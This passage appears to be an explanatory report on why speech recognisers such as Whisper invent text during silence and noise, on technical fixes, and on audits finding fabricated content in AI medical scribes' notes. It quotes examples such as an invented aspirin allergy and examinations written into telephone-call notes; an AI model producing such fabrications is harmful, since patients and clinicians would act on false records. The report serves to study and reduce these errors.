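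If a video ends with ten seconds of music and a caption thanking the viewers, but nobody says the words aloud, training on that clip teaches Whisper that music can correspond to "Thank you for watching". A caption that appears a few seconds late can do the same for silence. Radford and colleagues also trained Whisper on some of the segments without speech, labelled as such. Whisper's training therefore included examples of when to write nothing and, very likely, examples of text where nobody was speaking.

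This explanation is plausible, but the link to particular captions is inferred. OpenAI released Whisper without its training data, so outsiders can't count how often captions thanking viewers accompany wordless audio. Koenecke and colleagues cite reporting that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4, one of its language models. That reporting is about how OpenAI used Whisper's output, and doesn't establish which videos Whisper was trained on.

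There is stronger evidence that training captions can cause Whisper to fabricate text. During development, Whisper tended to add speakers' names that were plausible but almost always wrong. Many of the web transcripts used in training name the speaker, even though a listener can rarely work out the name from 30 seconds of sound. Radford and colleagues trained the model a little further on transcripts without such labels, and the invented names disappeared.

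In later versions, invented sentences may also come from training on an earlier version's transcripts. OpenAI trained large-v3 on one million hours of web audio with loosely matched text and four million hours of audio transcribed by its predecessor, large-v2. Any sentence that large-v2 invented during a pause became a training example for large-v3 unless OpenAI filtered it out.

### How often noise alone produces text

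When Barański and colleagues (2025) fed Whisper large-v3 a range of non-speech sounds, it produced text for 40.3% of them. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, the output often consisted of repeated acknowledgements, phrases typical of subtitles, fillers, applause markers or words that imitate animal noises. The same phrases recurred often enough for Barański and colleagues to compile a list of them, which suggests that the decoder does not choose words at random. The recurrence of subtitle phrases fits the explanation based on captions but does not prove it.

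The rate also varied with clip length. This may reflect how the decoder builds up text step by step, but clip length also changes how much of the input is artificial silence. Whisper pads short clips to 30 seconds, so a two-second clip gets 28 seconds of silence and a 25-second clip gets five.

The 40.3% figure depends partly on which recordings were tested. With Whisper's built-in filter at the default setting, large-v3 wrote text for 21% of clips in one collection of everyday sounds, 44% in another and 76% in UrbanSound8K, a collection of city noise. Wang and colleagues got 99.97% on the same city recordings, counting any output. The filter probably accounts for most of the difference.

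Most of these outputs are shorter than a sentence. In the test by Wang and colleagues, Whisper transcribed 55.2% of the city recordings as just "so". Only 8.5% of the outputs (742 clips) were longer than five tokens. A stray "so" is unlikely to harm a patient, but in those 742 clips Whisper wrote a longer passage from noise alone.

All these rates come from recordings without speech. A consultation has speech before and after each pause, and a quiet room sounds different from street music or an air conditioner. The tests show that non-speech audio can cause a recogniser to invent text, but a hospital can't use them to predict how many pauses in its own recordings will do so.

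### Loops and carried-over text

Sometimes the decoder keeps repeating the same words. One speaker in the recordings used by Ginjala and colleagues read a sentence about an officer named Boyd, and Whisper wrote "the 1st day of the 1st day of the 1st day of".

A loop can start from an accidental repetition. Once a phrase appears twice in the text, a third appearance becomes more likely, and each further copy makes another more likely still. Clear speech would normally break the loop by making a different word more probable. When the audio is weak or missing, the decoder may keep repeating the phrase until it reaches its length limit. Glazer and colleagues traced these repetitions to specific interactions between the encoder and the decoder, so loops depend on how the decoder uses the sound as well as on the text it has already produced.

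OpenAI's software adds randomness to break out of loops. It starts at temperature 0, a setting at which the decoder always picks the most probable piece. It then checks how much a standard compression program can shrink the text, since repetitive text shrinks a great deal. If the text shrinks too much, or if average confidence is too low, the software tries again at a higher temperature, where less probable pieces can be picked.

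These retries may explain why Whisper produced different fabricated text for Koenecke and colleagues in April and May, even though they had left the temperature at 0. If OpenAI's online service worked like the published software, it would have raised the temperature for the clips it had trouble decoding. Koenecke and colleagues did not test this, and OpenAI may also have changed the model between the two runs.

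An error can also spread from one window to the next. Whisper receives the transcript of the previous 30 seconds as part of its text so far, which helps it spell a name consistently or interpret an unclear word. A doctor might ask "Any allergies?" at the end of one window and then type for half a minute. The next window contains only keyboard sounds, but the text the decoder is continuing ends with a question, and "No" is a very common continuation. If the decoder writes "No allergies.", that sentence becomes context for the following window.

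This case is hypothetical, but Radford and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate transcript in one window can harm the following ones. Their software withholds a window's text from the next window if it had to raise the temperature to 0.5 or more to produce that text. This may stop some bad passages from spreading, but it would not stop a fluent sentence that the model gave a high probability.

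They kept the feature because it helps on average. Across seven collections of long recordings, it lowered the word error rate from 10.2% to 10.0%. Accuracy improved on five collections but worsened on two, including excerpts from a late-night comedy show, where the error rate rose from 4.6% to 6.2%.

### Where violent and medical sentences come from

No published experiment explains why Whisper adds a killing in one place and an illness in another, but the mechanism suggests at least a partial answer. Web captions presumably include films, news reports, true-crime programmes and health advice, so the decoder has learned how sentences about violence and medicine usually run. It can add such a sentence simply because it is a likely continuation of what came before.

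Some examples from Koenecke and colleagues fit this account. One speaker described calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a "blood-soaked stroller". Another mentioned a firefighter, and Whisper added a worker who had "sustained critical shock". Both additions stay close to the subject of accidents and rescue.

The "terror knife" that appeared in the transcript after the words about a boy and his umbrella is harder to explain this way. Random choices at a higher temperature could have produced the phrase, and the decoder would then have continued the violent story. This is speculation, because nobody has reconstructed the steps that led to the sentence.

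If this explanation is right, a recogniser trained further on medical conversations should invent fewer sentences thanking viewers and more that would fit a consultation. Its fabrications might be rarer but harder to notice. None of the experiments described here tested a medical recogniser.

### Older designs tie text to the sound

Many older recognisers have no decoder of this kind. A common method, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), divides the recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second. For each slice, the model outputs a character or a blank. Software then merges repeated characters and removes the blanks, so that "n, n, blank, o, o" becomes "no". In the basic version, the words already written don't influence the next character, so a wrong first word can't cause the model to write a whole sentence. Silence should produce only blanks.

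Whisper wrote text for nearly every clip of city noise. When Wang and colleagues ran Conformer-CTC, a CTC model, on the same noise, it wrote text for 13.52% of clips. The two models also had different training data, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of design alone. But the gap is very large and agrees with what the mechanism predicts.

The errors also look different. Ginjala and colleagues replaced parts of recordings with silence and gave them to wav2vec2, another CTC model without a language model. Most of the words it added were garbled imitations of sounds, and fewer than 2% were repetitions. Readers will at least recognise garbled words as errors.

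The main argument against returning to this design is accuracy. On unaltered recordings of Americans reading prompts, wav2vec2 had a word error rate of 32%, compared with 8% for Whisper large-v3. Part of the difference comes from training, since wav2vec2 had learned to transcribe from 960 hours of audiobooks. But a decoder that uses context can also work out words that are unclear in the audio, and the same ability lets it add words that nobody said.

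### Do recognisers built on language models share the fault?

Some newer recognisers replace Whisper's decoder with a large language model already trained on vast amounts of text. An encoder converts the recording into a form that the language model can process, and the language model generates the transcript. It still generates each piece from the audio and the text so far, so the same mistake remains possible. The mistake could be more common in these systems, because the language model has learned much more about which words usually follow each other.

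The test with "white lice" supports that concern. Qwen2-Audio, which combines Whisper's encoder with a language model, preferred the expected word in 251 of the 700 recordings, compared with 153 for Whisper.

Ginjala and colleagues took about 26,000 recordings, silenced 30% of each, spread over several places, and counted the added words. Their results were more varied.

| Recogniser | Decoder | Added words | Share that were repetitions |
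|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | Trained with the recogniser | 51,797 | 86% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Trained with the recogniser | 10,365 | 35% |
| Granite-Speech 2B and 8B | Language model | 7,689 and 10,187 | 49–57% |
| Canary-Qwen | Language model | 4,552 | 30% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | Language model | 1,353 | 3% |

Qwen3-ASR added far fewer words than any version of Whisper in the table, while the larger Granite model added almost as many as Whisper large-v3. Ginjala and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the encoder. Granite compresses the sound heavily before the language model receives it. Qwen3-ASR compresses it much less, so its language model receives more acoustic detail. They say they can't fully separate this effect from differences in training data.

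The newer recognisers, from 2025 and 2026, do worse when a recording contains no usable speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of whispered speech and not of OpenAI's Whisper model, tested recognisers on 1,000 clips of machine hum, wind and other noise. The team's fine-tuned version of Qwen2-Audio wrote text for 35.5% of the clips, Fun-ASR for 29.3%, and Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR for 25.2% each.

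Xu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult clips. Some contain very faint speech beneath the noise, so a few of the outputs may have been based on real speech. Xu and colleagues did not report a result for OpenAI's Whisper, an older model, on this set, so it cannot be compared directly.

Qwen3-ASR's two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Every recording in the first test contained speech, and most of the sound remained after the cuts to guide the language model. Most clips in the second had nothing to transcribe, and a clip counted as a failure if the model wrote even one word.

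## Can the recogniser be made to stay silent?

Engineers can try to keep fabricated text out of a transcript by processing the recording before it reaches the recogniser, changing the model, or correcting its output. Several fixes remove most of the text that Whisper produces from silence and noise. Those that change the model often make it worse at transcribing real speech, and a fix that deletes a patient's words also makes the record wrong.

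### Removing the pauses first

The simplest fix is to put a voice activity detector in front of the recogniser. The software then passes on only the stretches with speech, so if a doctor types for half a minute without speaking, the recogniser never receives that audio.

*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) tested this on speech with added pauses, which is closer to a consultation than noise alone. The study took 80 short clips that Whisper transcribed correctly and added non-speech sound before the words, after them, or both. Whisper produced a loop or a known stock phrase in 0.3% of the files with one second of added sound, and in 44.5% of those with 30 seconds.

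They then compared two detectors, WebRTC and Silero, on a new set of sounds. Without a detector, Whisper's word error rate was 104.8%, because it added more words than the speakers had said. WebRTC reduced the rate to 68.3%, and Silero reduced it to 8.0%. A vendor's statement that its product uses a detector is therefore of little use unless the vendor also names the detector.

A speech detector can also cut out a quiet voice. *Why Whisper invents words during silence, and how to stop it* (Popular AI, 2026) recommends a detector as the first remedy, but also recommends testing that it keeps soft speech. A detector also can't stop Whisper from adding a sentence to a passage that contains speech. In the AphasiaBank recordings, pauses seemed to account for only part of the fabricated text, so removing them would probably leave some of it.

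### Whisper's own thresholds

Whisper's built-in filter discards the text from a window of audio if the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability, a measure of the decoder's confidence, is below −1.0. An average of −1.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% for each piece of text.

With the invented probabilities from the earlier example (0.34, 0.97, 0.60, 0.93 and 0.95), "Thank you for watching" has an average log-probability of −0.35. This is well above the limit, so the sentence stays in the transcript however high the no-speech probability is.

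When Aparin and colleagues applied this rule to UrbanSound8K, a collection of city noise, 96% of the clips still passed as speech. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala got the lower figure of 76% by discarding text based on the no-speech probability alone. When they tightened the limit from 0.6 to 0.5, the average rate on three noise collections fell from 29.5% to 20.4% for the medium-sized Whisper, but only from 47.2% to 46.0% for large-v3.

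The compression check catches loops, but a single invented sentence contains little repetition and passes.

Some production software lacks these checks altogether. They belong to the program that OpenAI wrote around the model, and companies often run the model with other software. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a program for serving large models to many users, has no setting for any of the three thresholds or for stopping text from carrying over between windows. Detectors and phrase lists are separate programs that a company can still run before or after the model, so Zolkepli goes too far in concluding that they disappear in such a system too.

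### Lists of known phrases

Software can also search a transcript for the false phrases that Whisper produces most often. Across 301,317 non-speech recordings, Barański and colleagues found that "thank you" made up 25% of the texts Whisper output and "thanks for watching" another 10%. They wrote a program that deletes repeated text and any phrase on their list of common false outputs. On the speech with added sounds, this program alone reduced the word error rate from 104.8% to 17.1%. With the Silero detector as well, the rate fell to 6.5%, slightly lower than with the detector alone.

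After this clean-up they detected no remaining hallucinations, but they were counting only loops and listed phrases, which are exactly what the program deletes.

A list of phrases to delete can't include ordinary ones such as "thank you", "okay" and "so", because patients say them all the time. Barański and colleagues therefore left out anything common in English, including the text Whisper invented most often. "No allergies" would have to stay off a medical list for the same reason. A list also misses sentences that Whisper invents only once, which made up about a third of the invented texts.

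Zolkepli merged several such lists into one of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. On clips without speech, 54% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched a phrase on the list. On clips from the same source that contained speech, about a fifth of the outputs also matched, and people had presumably said some of those phrases. A list is therefore safest where a detector has already found no speech, but in that case the software could discard the text without a list.

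### Transcribing the recording twice

An AI scribe could transcribe each recording twice, as Koenecke and colleagues did, and highlight the passages that differ. This would roughly double the computation and would still miss fabricated text that appears both times.

Comparing two different recognisers should catch more, because they are less likely to make the same mistake. When Zolkepli collected recordings on which large-v3 had got stuck in a loop, the turbo version looped on only 17% of them. Stock phrases are harder to catch, since two versions of Whisper might both write "Thank you" for the same silence.

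An older recogniser that ties its text closely to the sound would be a more independent check. Barański and colleagues suggest aligning a suspicious phrase with the recording using one such recogniser, wav2vec2. If the sounds of the phrase are improbable at that point in the recording, or would have to be implausibly short or long, the phrase is probably invented. They note that the extra computation may be too much for some products.

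### Changing the signals inside the model

Two 2026 studies tried to correct Whisper while it runs, without retraining it. Aparin and colleagues worked on the encoder. They used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to translate the encoder's numbers into 10,240 features, only 50 of which are active at any moment. They then trained a classifier to find which features best predict that Whisper will write text for a clip without speech. Using a technique called steering, they shifted the ten most predictive features in the direction associated with silence.

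Steering two layers of large-v3 reduced the share of about 27,000 noise recordings that passed as speech from 86.9% to 27.3%. The researchers describe the loss of English accuracy as small, but the word error rate rose from 4.0% to 7.6% on the harder of two audiobook collections. Steering only the last layer was a better compromise, with 29.0% of the noise recordings passing as speech and a word error rate of 4.9% on the same collection.

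On one large collection of Chinese speech, steering two layers raised the share of wrong characters from 10.5% to 66.2%. The researchers think this is partly because the autoencoder's training data included no Chinese speech. A clinic whose patients speak several languages could not use this version.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala worked on the decoder. They compared its internal numbers for noise clips that made Whisper write text with those for noise clips that it correctly left blank. In large-v3, four directions captured the main differences. While Whisper runs, their method removes whatever part of the decoder's state lies along those directions:

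**h′ = h − (h·b₁)b₁ − (h·b₂)b₂ − (h·b₃)b₃ − (h·b₄)b₄**

Here h is the list of numbers inside the decoder and b₁ to b₄ are the four directions. This operation, called projection, raises the no-speech probability for noise, so Whisper's threshold rejects more of it. The method would therefore help much less in software without that threshold.

The researchers tested two versions, one that applies the projection to every recording and a gated one that first runs Whisper normally and applies the projection only if the no-speech probability is at least 0.05. They compared both with simpler fixes for large-v3.

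| Fix | Noise clips with text (average of three collections) | Word error rate on clear audiobooks | Speech clips rejected as silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the default threshold | 47.2% | 4.1% | 0.04% |
| Stricter no-speech threshold | 46.0% | 4.2% | 0.08% |
| Voice activity detector (WhisperX) | 5.2% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Gated projection | 4.1% | 6.2% | 2.9% |
| Projection on every recording | 0.9% | 13.0% | 10.5% |

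Gated projection silenced slightly more noise than the detector, but it rejected about 75 of 2,620 clips of clear speech. The researchers consider this a favourable balance and value the fact that it needs no second program. For medical notes the detector looks better, because it cost nothing in accuracy on this test. (WhisperX also divides recordings differently from OpenAI's software, so the detector may not explain all of its advantage.)

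Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala also suggest that software could flag doubtful passages for a second transcription or a human check instead of deleting them. That would reduce the harm from wrongly rejected speech, provided somebody listens to the flagged passages.

### Retraining Whisper on silence

Retraining changes the model itself, so every copy of the retrained model includes the fix. The usual method is to add recordings of noise, paired with blank transcripts, to the training data. Wang and colleagues used this method to retrain the three attention heads they had linked to fabricated text. Their retrained large-v3 wrote text for 15.5% of the city-noise clips, and its word error rate on clear audiobooks rose only from 2.1% to 2.2%. That is a much better balance between silence on noise and accuracy on speech than steering or projection achieved, but they have not released the model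 for others to test.

Zolkepli built a benchmark that tests whether a recogniser stays silent over noise and whether it still transcribes spoken versions of the phrases Whisper tends to invent. The second test is needed because a model that never writes anything would get a perfect score on the first. Speech synthesisers produced the spoken phrases in 83 languages.

Zolkepli ran every model without the built-in thresholds and always took the most probable next piece of text. With these settings, large-v3 wrote words for 26 of 42 clips (61.9%) of room tone, the faint background sound of a quiet room. It wrote something for all 42, though sometimes only punctuation. It also wrote words for 89.9% of 1,168 other non-speech sounds.

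A Malay version of Whisper, which Mesolitica trained partly on noise, stayed silent much more often. It produced words for 16.7% of the room-tone clips and 9.3% of the other sounds. But it recovered only 41.1% of the spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3 and 68.0% for turbo, the version Mesolitica started from. It also produced no text for 58% of the clips in which a word or phrase was repeated.

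Zolkepli attributes these losses to training on noise without spoken examples of the same phrases. The comparison doesn't establish this, because specialising in Malay had badly damaged the model's performance in other languages. A second Malay version from Mesolitica wrote words over noise far more often but recovered even fewer phrases (31.3%).

### Teaching the same phrases as speech

Zolkepli's own training experiment is stronger evidence. It consists of 33 matched pairs of retrained large-v3 models. Both models in each pair trained on the same noise, music and ordinary speech, but one also trained on 22,845 synthetic recordings of phrases such as "thank you for watching", labelled with the words spoken. That model could learn to write nothing for noise and to write the phrase when somebody says it.

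The spoken examples raised the share of phrases recovered in 32 of the 33 pairs. In 31 pairs they also reduced how often the model wrote words for real recordings without speech. The table shows the model that Zolkepli judged best, its counterpart without the spoken phrases, and the quietest model in the experiment.

| Version of large-v3 | Voice-free clips with words | Spoken phrases recovered | English word error rate | Character error rate, average of 58 languages |
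|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| Best model, with spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |
| Its partner, without them | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
| Quietest model, without them | 7.1% | 29.2% | 11.3% | 83.9% |

The best model also wrote words for only one of the 42 room-tone clips (2.4%), so a recogniser can learn to write less when nobody is speaking while also transcribing these phrases more accurately. But its partner wrote even less on the voice-free clips, and this was one of only two pairs in which the spoken phrases made the model write more over noise. In this pair, the extra examples mainly protected accuracy.

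Zolkepli chose the voice-free clips because Whisper had failed on them, so the original model's 99.9% is largely a result of the selection, and the 47.8% is not a rate for ordinary recordings. The Silero detector had also found no speech in these clips, so a product that ran it before Whisper, at the same settings, would never have sent them to Whisper.

In English, the best retrained model makes about one more error per 170 words than the original, and its word error rate of 4.1% is just above the 4.0% that Zolkepli treats as the limit for a model anyone would release. Error rates rose more in other languages, and all 66 retrained models did worse than the original on the 58-language test. (The original's average error rate is already high because Whisper can barely transcribe some of the languages, such as Amharic.) The gain in recovered phrases may be partly specific to synthetic voices,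 since the training and test phrases came from the same speech synthesisers.

The experiment also complicates the explanation based on three attention heads. Retraining only Whisper's attention layers did little to silence it, no matter how many of their weights Zolkepli adjusted. Retraining the feed-forward layers as well, which process each position separately, reduced the number of words Whisper wrote over noise in all 15 comparisons that included the spoken phrases.

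Xu and colleagues report a better result with a different recogniser. They trained Qwen2-Audio to estimate how unreliable each part of a recording is and give unreliable parts less weight. The trained model wrote text for 4.5% of their difficult noise clips, compared with 35.5% for an ordinary fine-tuned version. It also transcribed whispered speech more accurately, so it was not staying silent by ignoring faint voices. The researchers designed both the test and the model, and nobody has yet shown the same result on medical conversations.

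### Why clean test recordings hide the fault

A developer who tests on tidy recordings may never see the problem. Zolkepli ran large-v3 on several public collections and counted clips whose transcripts contained a loop, or words where the Silero detector found no speech. The failure rate was 54.7% on YouTube clips not trimmed to the speech, 2.9% on meetings recorded with distant microphones, 0.4% on podcasts and YouTube videos trimmed to the speech, and 0.05% on speeches in parliament.

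A consultation recorded by a phone on a desk is probably most like the meetings. Even 2.9% may be too low for such recordings, because the count leaves out invented sentences attached to real speech.

The same trimming can pass Whisper's fault to recognisers trained on its transcripts. Two such recognisers are Distil-Whisper, a smaller and faster model, and Kotoba-Whisper, a Japanese one. Nvidia also used Whisper's transcripts to build Granary, the collection it used to train its Canary-1B-v2 and Parakeet recognisers.

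Some developers who train a new model on Whisper's transcripts filter out the bad ones first, which stops the new model from copying the invented sentences in them. But filtering also removes the recordings that could have taught the model to write nothing. If Whisper writes "Thank you for watching" over music, the filter deletes the whole example instead of correcting the transcript to a blank. The new model is then trained mostly on clean speech, with few examples where the correct transcript is blank.

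Zolkepli's argument is plausible, but the benchmark included none of these models, so it doesn't show how much of the fault they inherited. Nvidia also added non-speech audio when it trained Canary-1B-v2, to reduce hallucinations.

### OpenAI's models after Whisper

OpenAI has released several transcription models since Whisper. OpenAI's *Introducing our next generation audio models* emphasises that the first of them, gpt-4o-transcribe, has a lower word error rate than Whisper, but this doesn't establish that it fabricates text less often.

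OpenAI later published a more relevant comparison. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) describes an internal test with background noise, silence and intermittent speech. A new version of gpt-4o-mini-transcribe produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than Whisper v2 and about 70% fewer than the earlier GPT-4o transcription models. These figures imply that the earlier models produced about a third as many hallucinations as Whisper v2. OpenAI did not give the underlying rates, so a hospital can't work out how often the new version still invents text.

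GPT-Transcribe followed in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-Live-Transcribe and GPT-Transcribe* gives accuracy figures but no rate of fabrication. The model also accepts keywords, such as the names of medicines that may come up. Keywords could help the model spell a rare drug's name correctly, but they might also lead it to write the name of a drug that nobody mentioned. In *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026), OpenAI tells developers to test for this "keyword hallucination".

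The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor but can't catch ElevenLabs* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured a word error rate of 3.31% for GPT-Transcribe, 0.7 percentage points below its predecessor's. No outside group appears to have published a fabrication rate for the model, so outside tests don't settle whether it can be made to stay silent.

Tests of other recent models suggest that this measurement is worth making. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven widely used recognisers and found that they often invented plausible speech when the audio was incomplete or degraded. *From Transcription to Reformulation* (2026) tested models on 520 clips of noise, silence, music and very weak speech, and found large differences between them. StepAudio-R1 invented the least, followed by a version of Qwen-ASR, while models built for more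 open-ended writing tended to invent more.

*HalluAudio* (2026) asked 11 audio models what the speaker said in a clip with no intelligible speech. GPT-4o-Audio-Preview, which is related to OpenAI's transcription models but can also converse about a recording, answered with a sentence about a crisis in higher education and rising tuition costs. Five other models also invented speech. The question presupposed a speaker, which may have encouraged these answers, and a single clip can't show how often models do this.

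OpenAI will shut down its online Whisper service, along with the GPT-4o transcription models, on February 26, 2027, according to OpenAI's *Transcription*. Copies of Whisper that companies have already downloaded will keep working.

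## How much invented text do AI scribes put in patient notes?

The language model that writes the note can also invent things, even when the transcript is perfect. Audits have found errors in from 6% to nearly all of AI scribes' notes. Much of that range comes from differences in what the auditors counted as an error and how strictly they judged it.

### What the note-writing stage adds

To write a note, the model has to interpret the conversation as well as shorten it. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared notes from three commercial scribes, labelled A, B and C, with transcripts of the same consultations. Its examples show several ways a note can contain information that was not in the conversation.

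Scribes sometimes make up missing details about the patient. In one consultation the patient's name was inaudible, and Scribe C called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug that nobody had mentioned. It also described a man who said his name was John Smith as "a 32-year-old woman". Scribe A described several patients as female from the first line of the note, although nobody had stated their sex.

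Scribes also record plans as completed acts. One patient still had to arrange an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) with reception, but Scribe C wrote that the clinic had performed it that day. When a doctor offered a choice between two antibiotics, Scribe C listed both as prescriptions. When another doctor proposed a thumb spica (a splint) and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, Scribe A wrote "Thumb spica applied".

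Other additions make vague details precise. One patient spoke of "last December", and Scribe C wrote December 2025, a year that contradicted the patient's stated age. Some added dates are easier to defend, since a scribe in a real clinic has the date of the visit and can convert "yesterday" to a calendar date.

Scribes B and C wrote physical examinations into the notes of telephone calls. During one call, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. Scribe C's note still has an examination section that describes the patient's rash. The description may be correct, but the note presents what the patient said as something the doctor observed, and a later doctor will probably give it more weight. Fox and colleagues found this error in ten telephone consultations. They don't know how many of their other consultations were by telephone, so they can't calculate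 a rate.

A scribe can also invent advice. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a cardiology clinic's account of using the scribe built into its record system, reports that cardiologists caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in the draft note for a patient who had described their history of cancer.

The format of a medical note may encourage such additions. A recogniser tends to write likely words when it should write nothing, and a note-writing model may similarly fill in a heading that should stay empty. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) gives this idea some support. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote 25 notes under each of several sets of instructions. The researchers revised one set so that the model would leave out any section the transcript had no information for, and mark a problem's status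 as unknown if nobody had mentioned it. Serious hallucinations fell from four to one, but these numbers are small and the revision also changed other things.

Another change to the process increased hallucinations from 9 to 54 across 25 notes. In this version, the software first broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from them. How a company sets up its model can therefore matter as much as which model it uses.

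### Errors in three commercial scribes

Fox and colleagues ran the three scribes on 142 test consultations. Of these, 57 were recorded British primary-care consultations between real clinicians and actors, 45 were simulated American visits, and 40 were scenarios the researchers wrote, most with deliberate traps. Scribes B and C processed the audio. Scribe A received the transcript instead and produced two versions of each note. Together the scribes produced 565 notes.

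The researchers then used AI models to look for errors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched every note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each compared these 5,898 candidates with the full transcript and were told to reject any candidate if they could reasonably defend the note. A third model settled disagreements. After this review, 618 candidates remained, about one in ten of those checked.

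At least one of these verified errors appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3% (95% range 27.0% to 35.6%). The rate was 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for Scribe B and 42.3% for Scribe C. Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products because Scribe A received its input in a different form.

None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which in many hospitals would supply the patient's name and sex. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%.

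| Type of error | Verified findings | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 207 | 33.5% | An ECG still to be arranged, recorded as done |
| Addition | 181 | 29.3% | A physical examination during a telephone call |
| Omission | 143 | 23.1% | The doctor's working diagnosis, missing from the note |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | 46 | 7.4% | Text under the wrong heading |
| Unclassified | 41 | 6.6% | |

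Additions are the error type closest to fabricated text, though this scheme counts an invented date as wrong output rather than an addition. The 31.3% covers every type of error, so the rate for fabricated text alone must be lower. Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes, or about 87. That leaves at least 90 notes with verified errors but no omissions, so between 16% and 31% of notes had at least one error other than an omission.

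In one of the most serious findings, a doctor asked a patient with chest pain about allergies, and the answer is inaudible on the recording. Scribe B listed an aspirin allergy in the note. Doctors give aspirin early when they suspect a heart attack, so this entry could lead them to withhold a treatment the patient needs.

The aspirin allergy could have come from Scribe B's speech recogniser or from its note-writing model, since Scribe B worked from the audio. Scribe A never received the recordings, so its errors must have arisen during note-writing. Scribe A had the lowest error rate, but the products differ in too many other ways to tell from this how much speech recognition contributed to the other products' errors.

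The headline figure also depended on the mix of test conversations. The scribes made errors in 43.4% of notes on the British recordings, but in 13.5% of notes on ten scenarios written by someone who did not know about the traps.

Two clinicians checked samples of the 618 findings without knowing which candidates the models had accepted. A physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But they also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates in their samples to be real errors. Either the models rejected real errors or clinicians tend to agree when shown a suspected one, and this check doesn't show which.

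The study comes from Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI systems, so the authors have a commercial interest in demand for such audits. They used no Composo product for the measurements, and they published their instructions to the models and all 618 findings. They withheld the notes because of the scribe companies' terms of service.

### The same notes under a different instruction

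Fox and colleagues also measured how much their result depended on the reviewer's instructions. They had Claude Opus 5 rejudge 1,295 possible errors in 115 of the notes, changing only the instruction. They had first told the model to reject a possible error whenever it could defend the note, and now told it to accept one if a reasonable reviewer would want a correction, even a minor one, before the note entered the record.

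| Reviewer | Instruction | Possible errors accepted | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient towards the suspected error | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The new instruction made Claude Opus 5 accept 902 candidates it had previously rejected and reject none it had previously accepted. Results also varied by reviewer, with GPT-5.5 finding errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 under the same strict instruction.

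Nobody knows which of these rates is correct, because there is no agreed standard for what counts as an error in a medical note. The 31.3% is best read as the share of notes with an error that was still judged to be one after hostile review. Nearly every note contained something a careful reader might want to fix, but much of that would be trivial.

Fabricated text is easier to judge than an omission because a reviewer can look for its source in the transcript, while judging an omission requires deciding what belonged in the note. The strict reviewers accepted 24.6% of the suspected fabrications and 6.1% of the suspected omissions. But the new instruction at least doubled the acceptance rate in every category large enough to compare, so counts of fabricated text also depend heavily on the reviewers' standard.

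The standard may also explain why earlier audits found a different mix of errors. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, tested two commercial scribes on scripted visits and used human reviewers. According to Fox and colleagues' summary, additions made up 4% of one product's errors and 11% of the other's, while omissions made up 83% and 54%. In Fox and colleagues' own study, additions made up 29.3% and omissions 23.1%. The studies tested different products, which could account for some of the gap, but strict reviewers who discard most suspected omissions also make additions a larger share of the errors counted.

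Auditors also disagree about which statements need a source. If a patient describes a sore throat and a runny nose, and the scribe writes "symptoms of a viral infection", one reviewer may see a reasonable summary and another a diagnosis that the doctor never made. Fox and colleagues cite research by a scribe company in which the share of notes with a suspected hallucination fell from 35.2% to 9.1% once reviewers accepted clinically reasonable inferences. In another company's study, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI-written notes, while clinicians working without help found them in 6.2% of the same notes.

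### Twenty scribes and two conversations in Ontario

A test in Canada covered many more products but far fewer conversations. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, chose scribes that health-care providers could buy. The agency sent the same two simulated recordings to every company that applied. Medical professionals then assessed whether the resulting notes were accurate and complete.

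The auditor reviewed the assessors' comments on the 20 companies that won approval and found that every one of their scribes had made errors.

| Problem in the notes | Scribes affected |
|---|---|
| Fabricated content | 9 of 20 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Key details about the patient's mental health missing in at least one test | 17 of 20 |
| Such details missing in both tests | 6 of 20 |

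The fabricated content included statements that there were "no masses found" and that the patient had anxiety, though nobody discussed either subject in the recordings. Some scribes added blood tests or a referral for therapy to the treatment plan.

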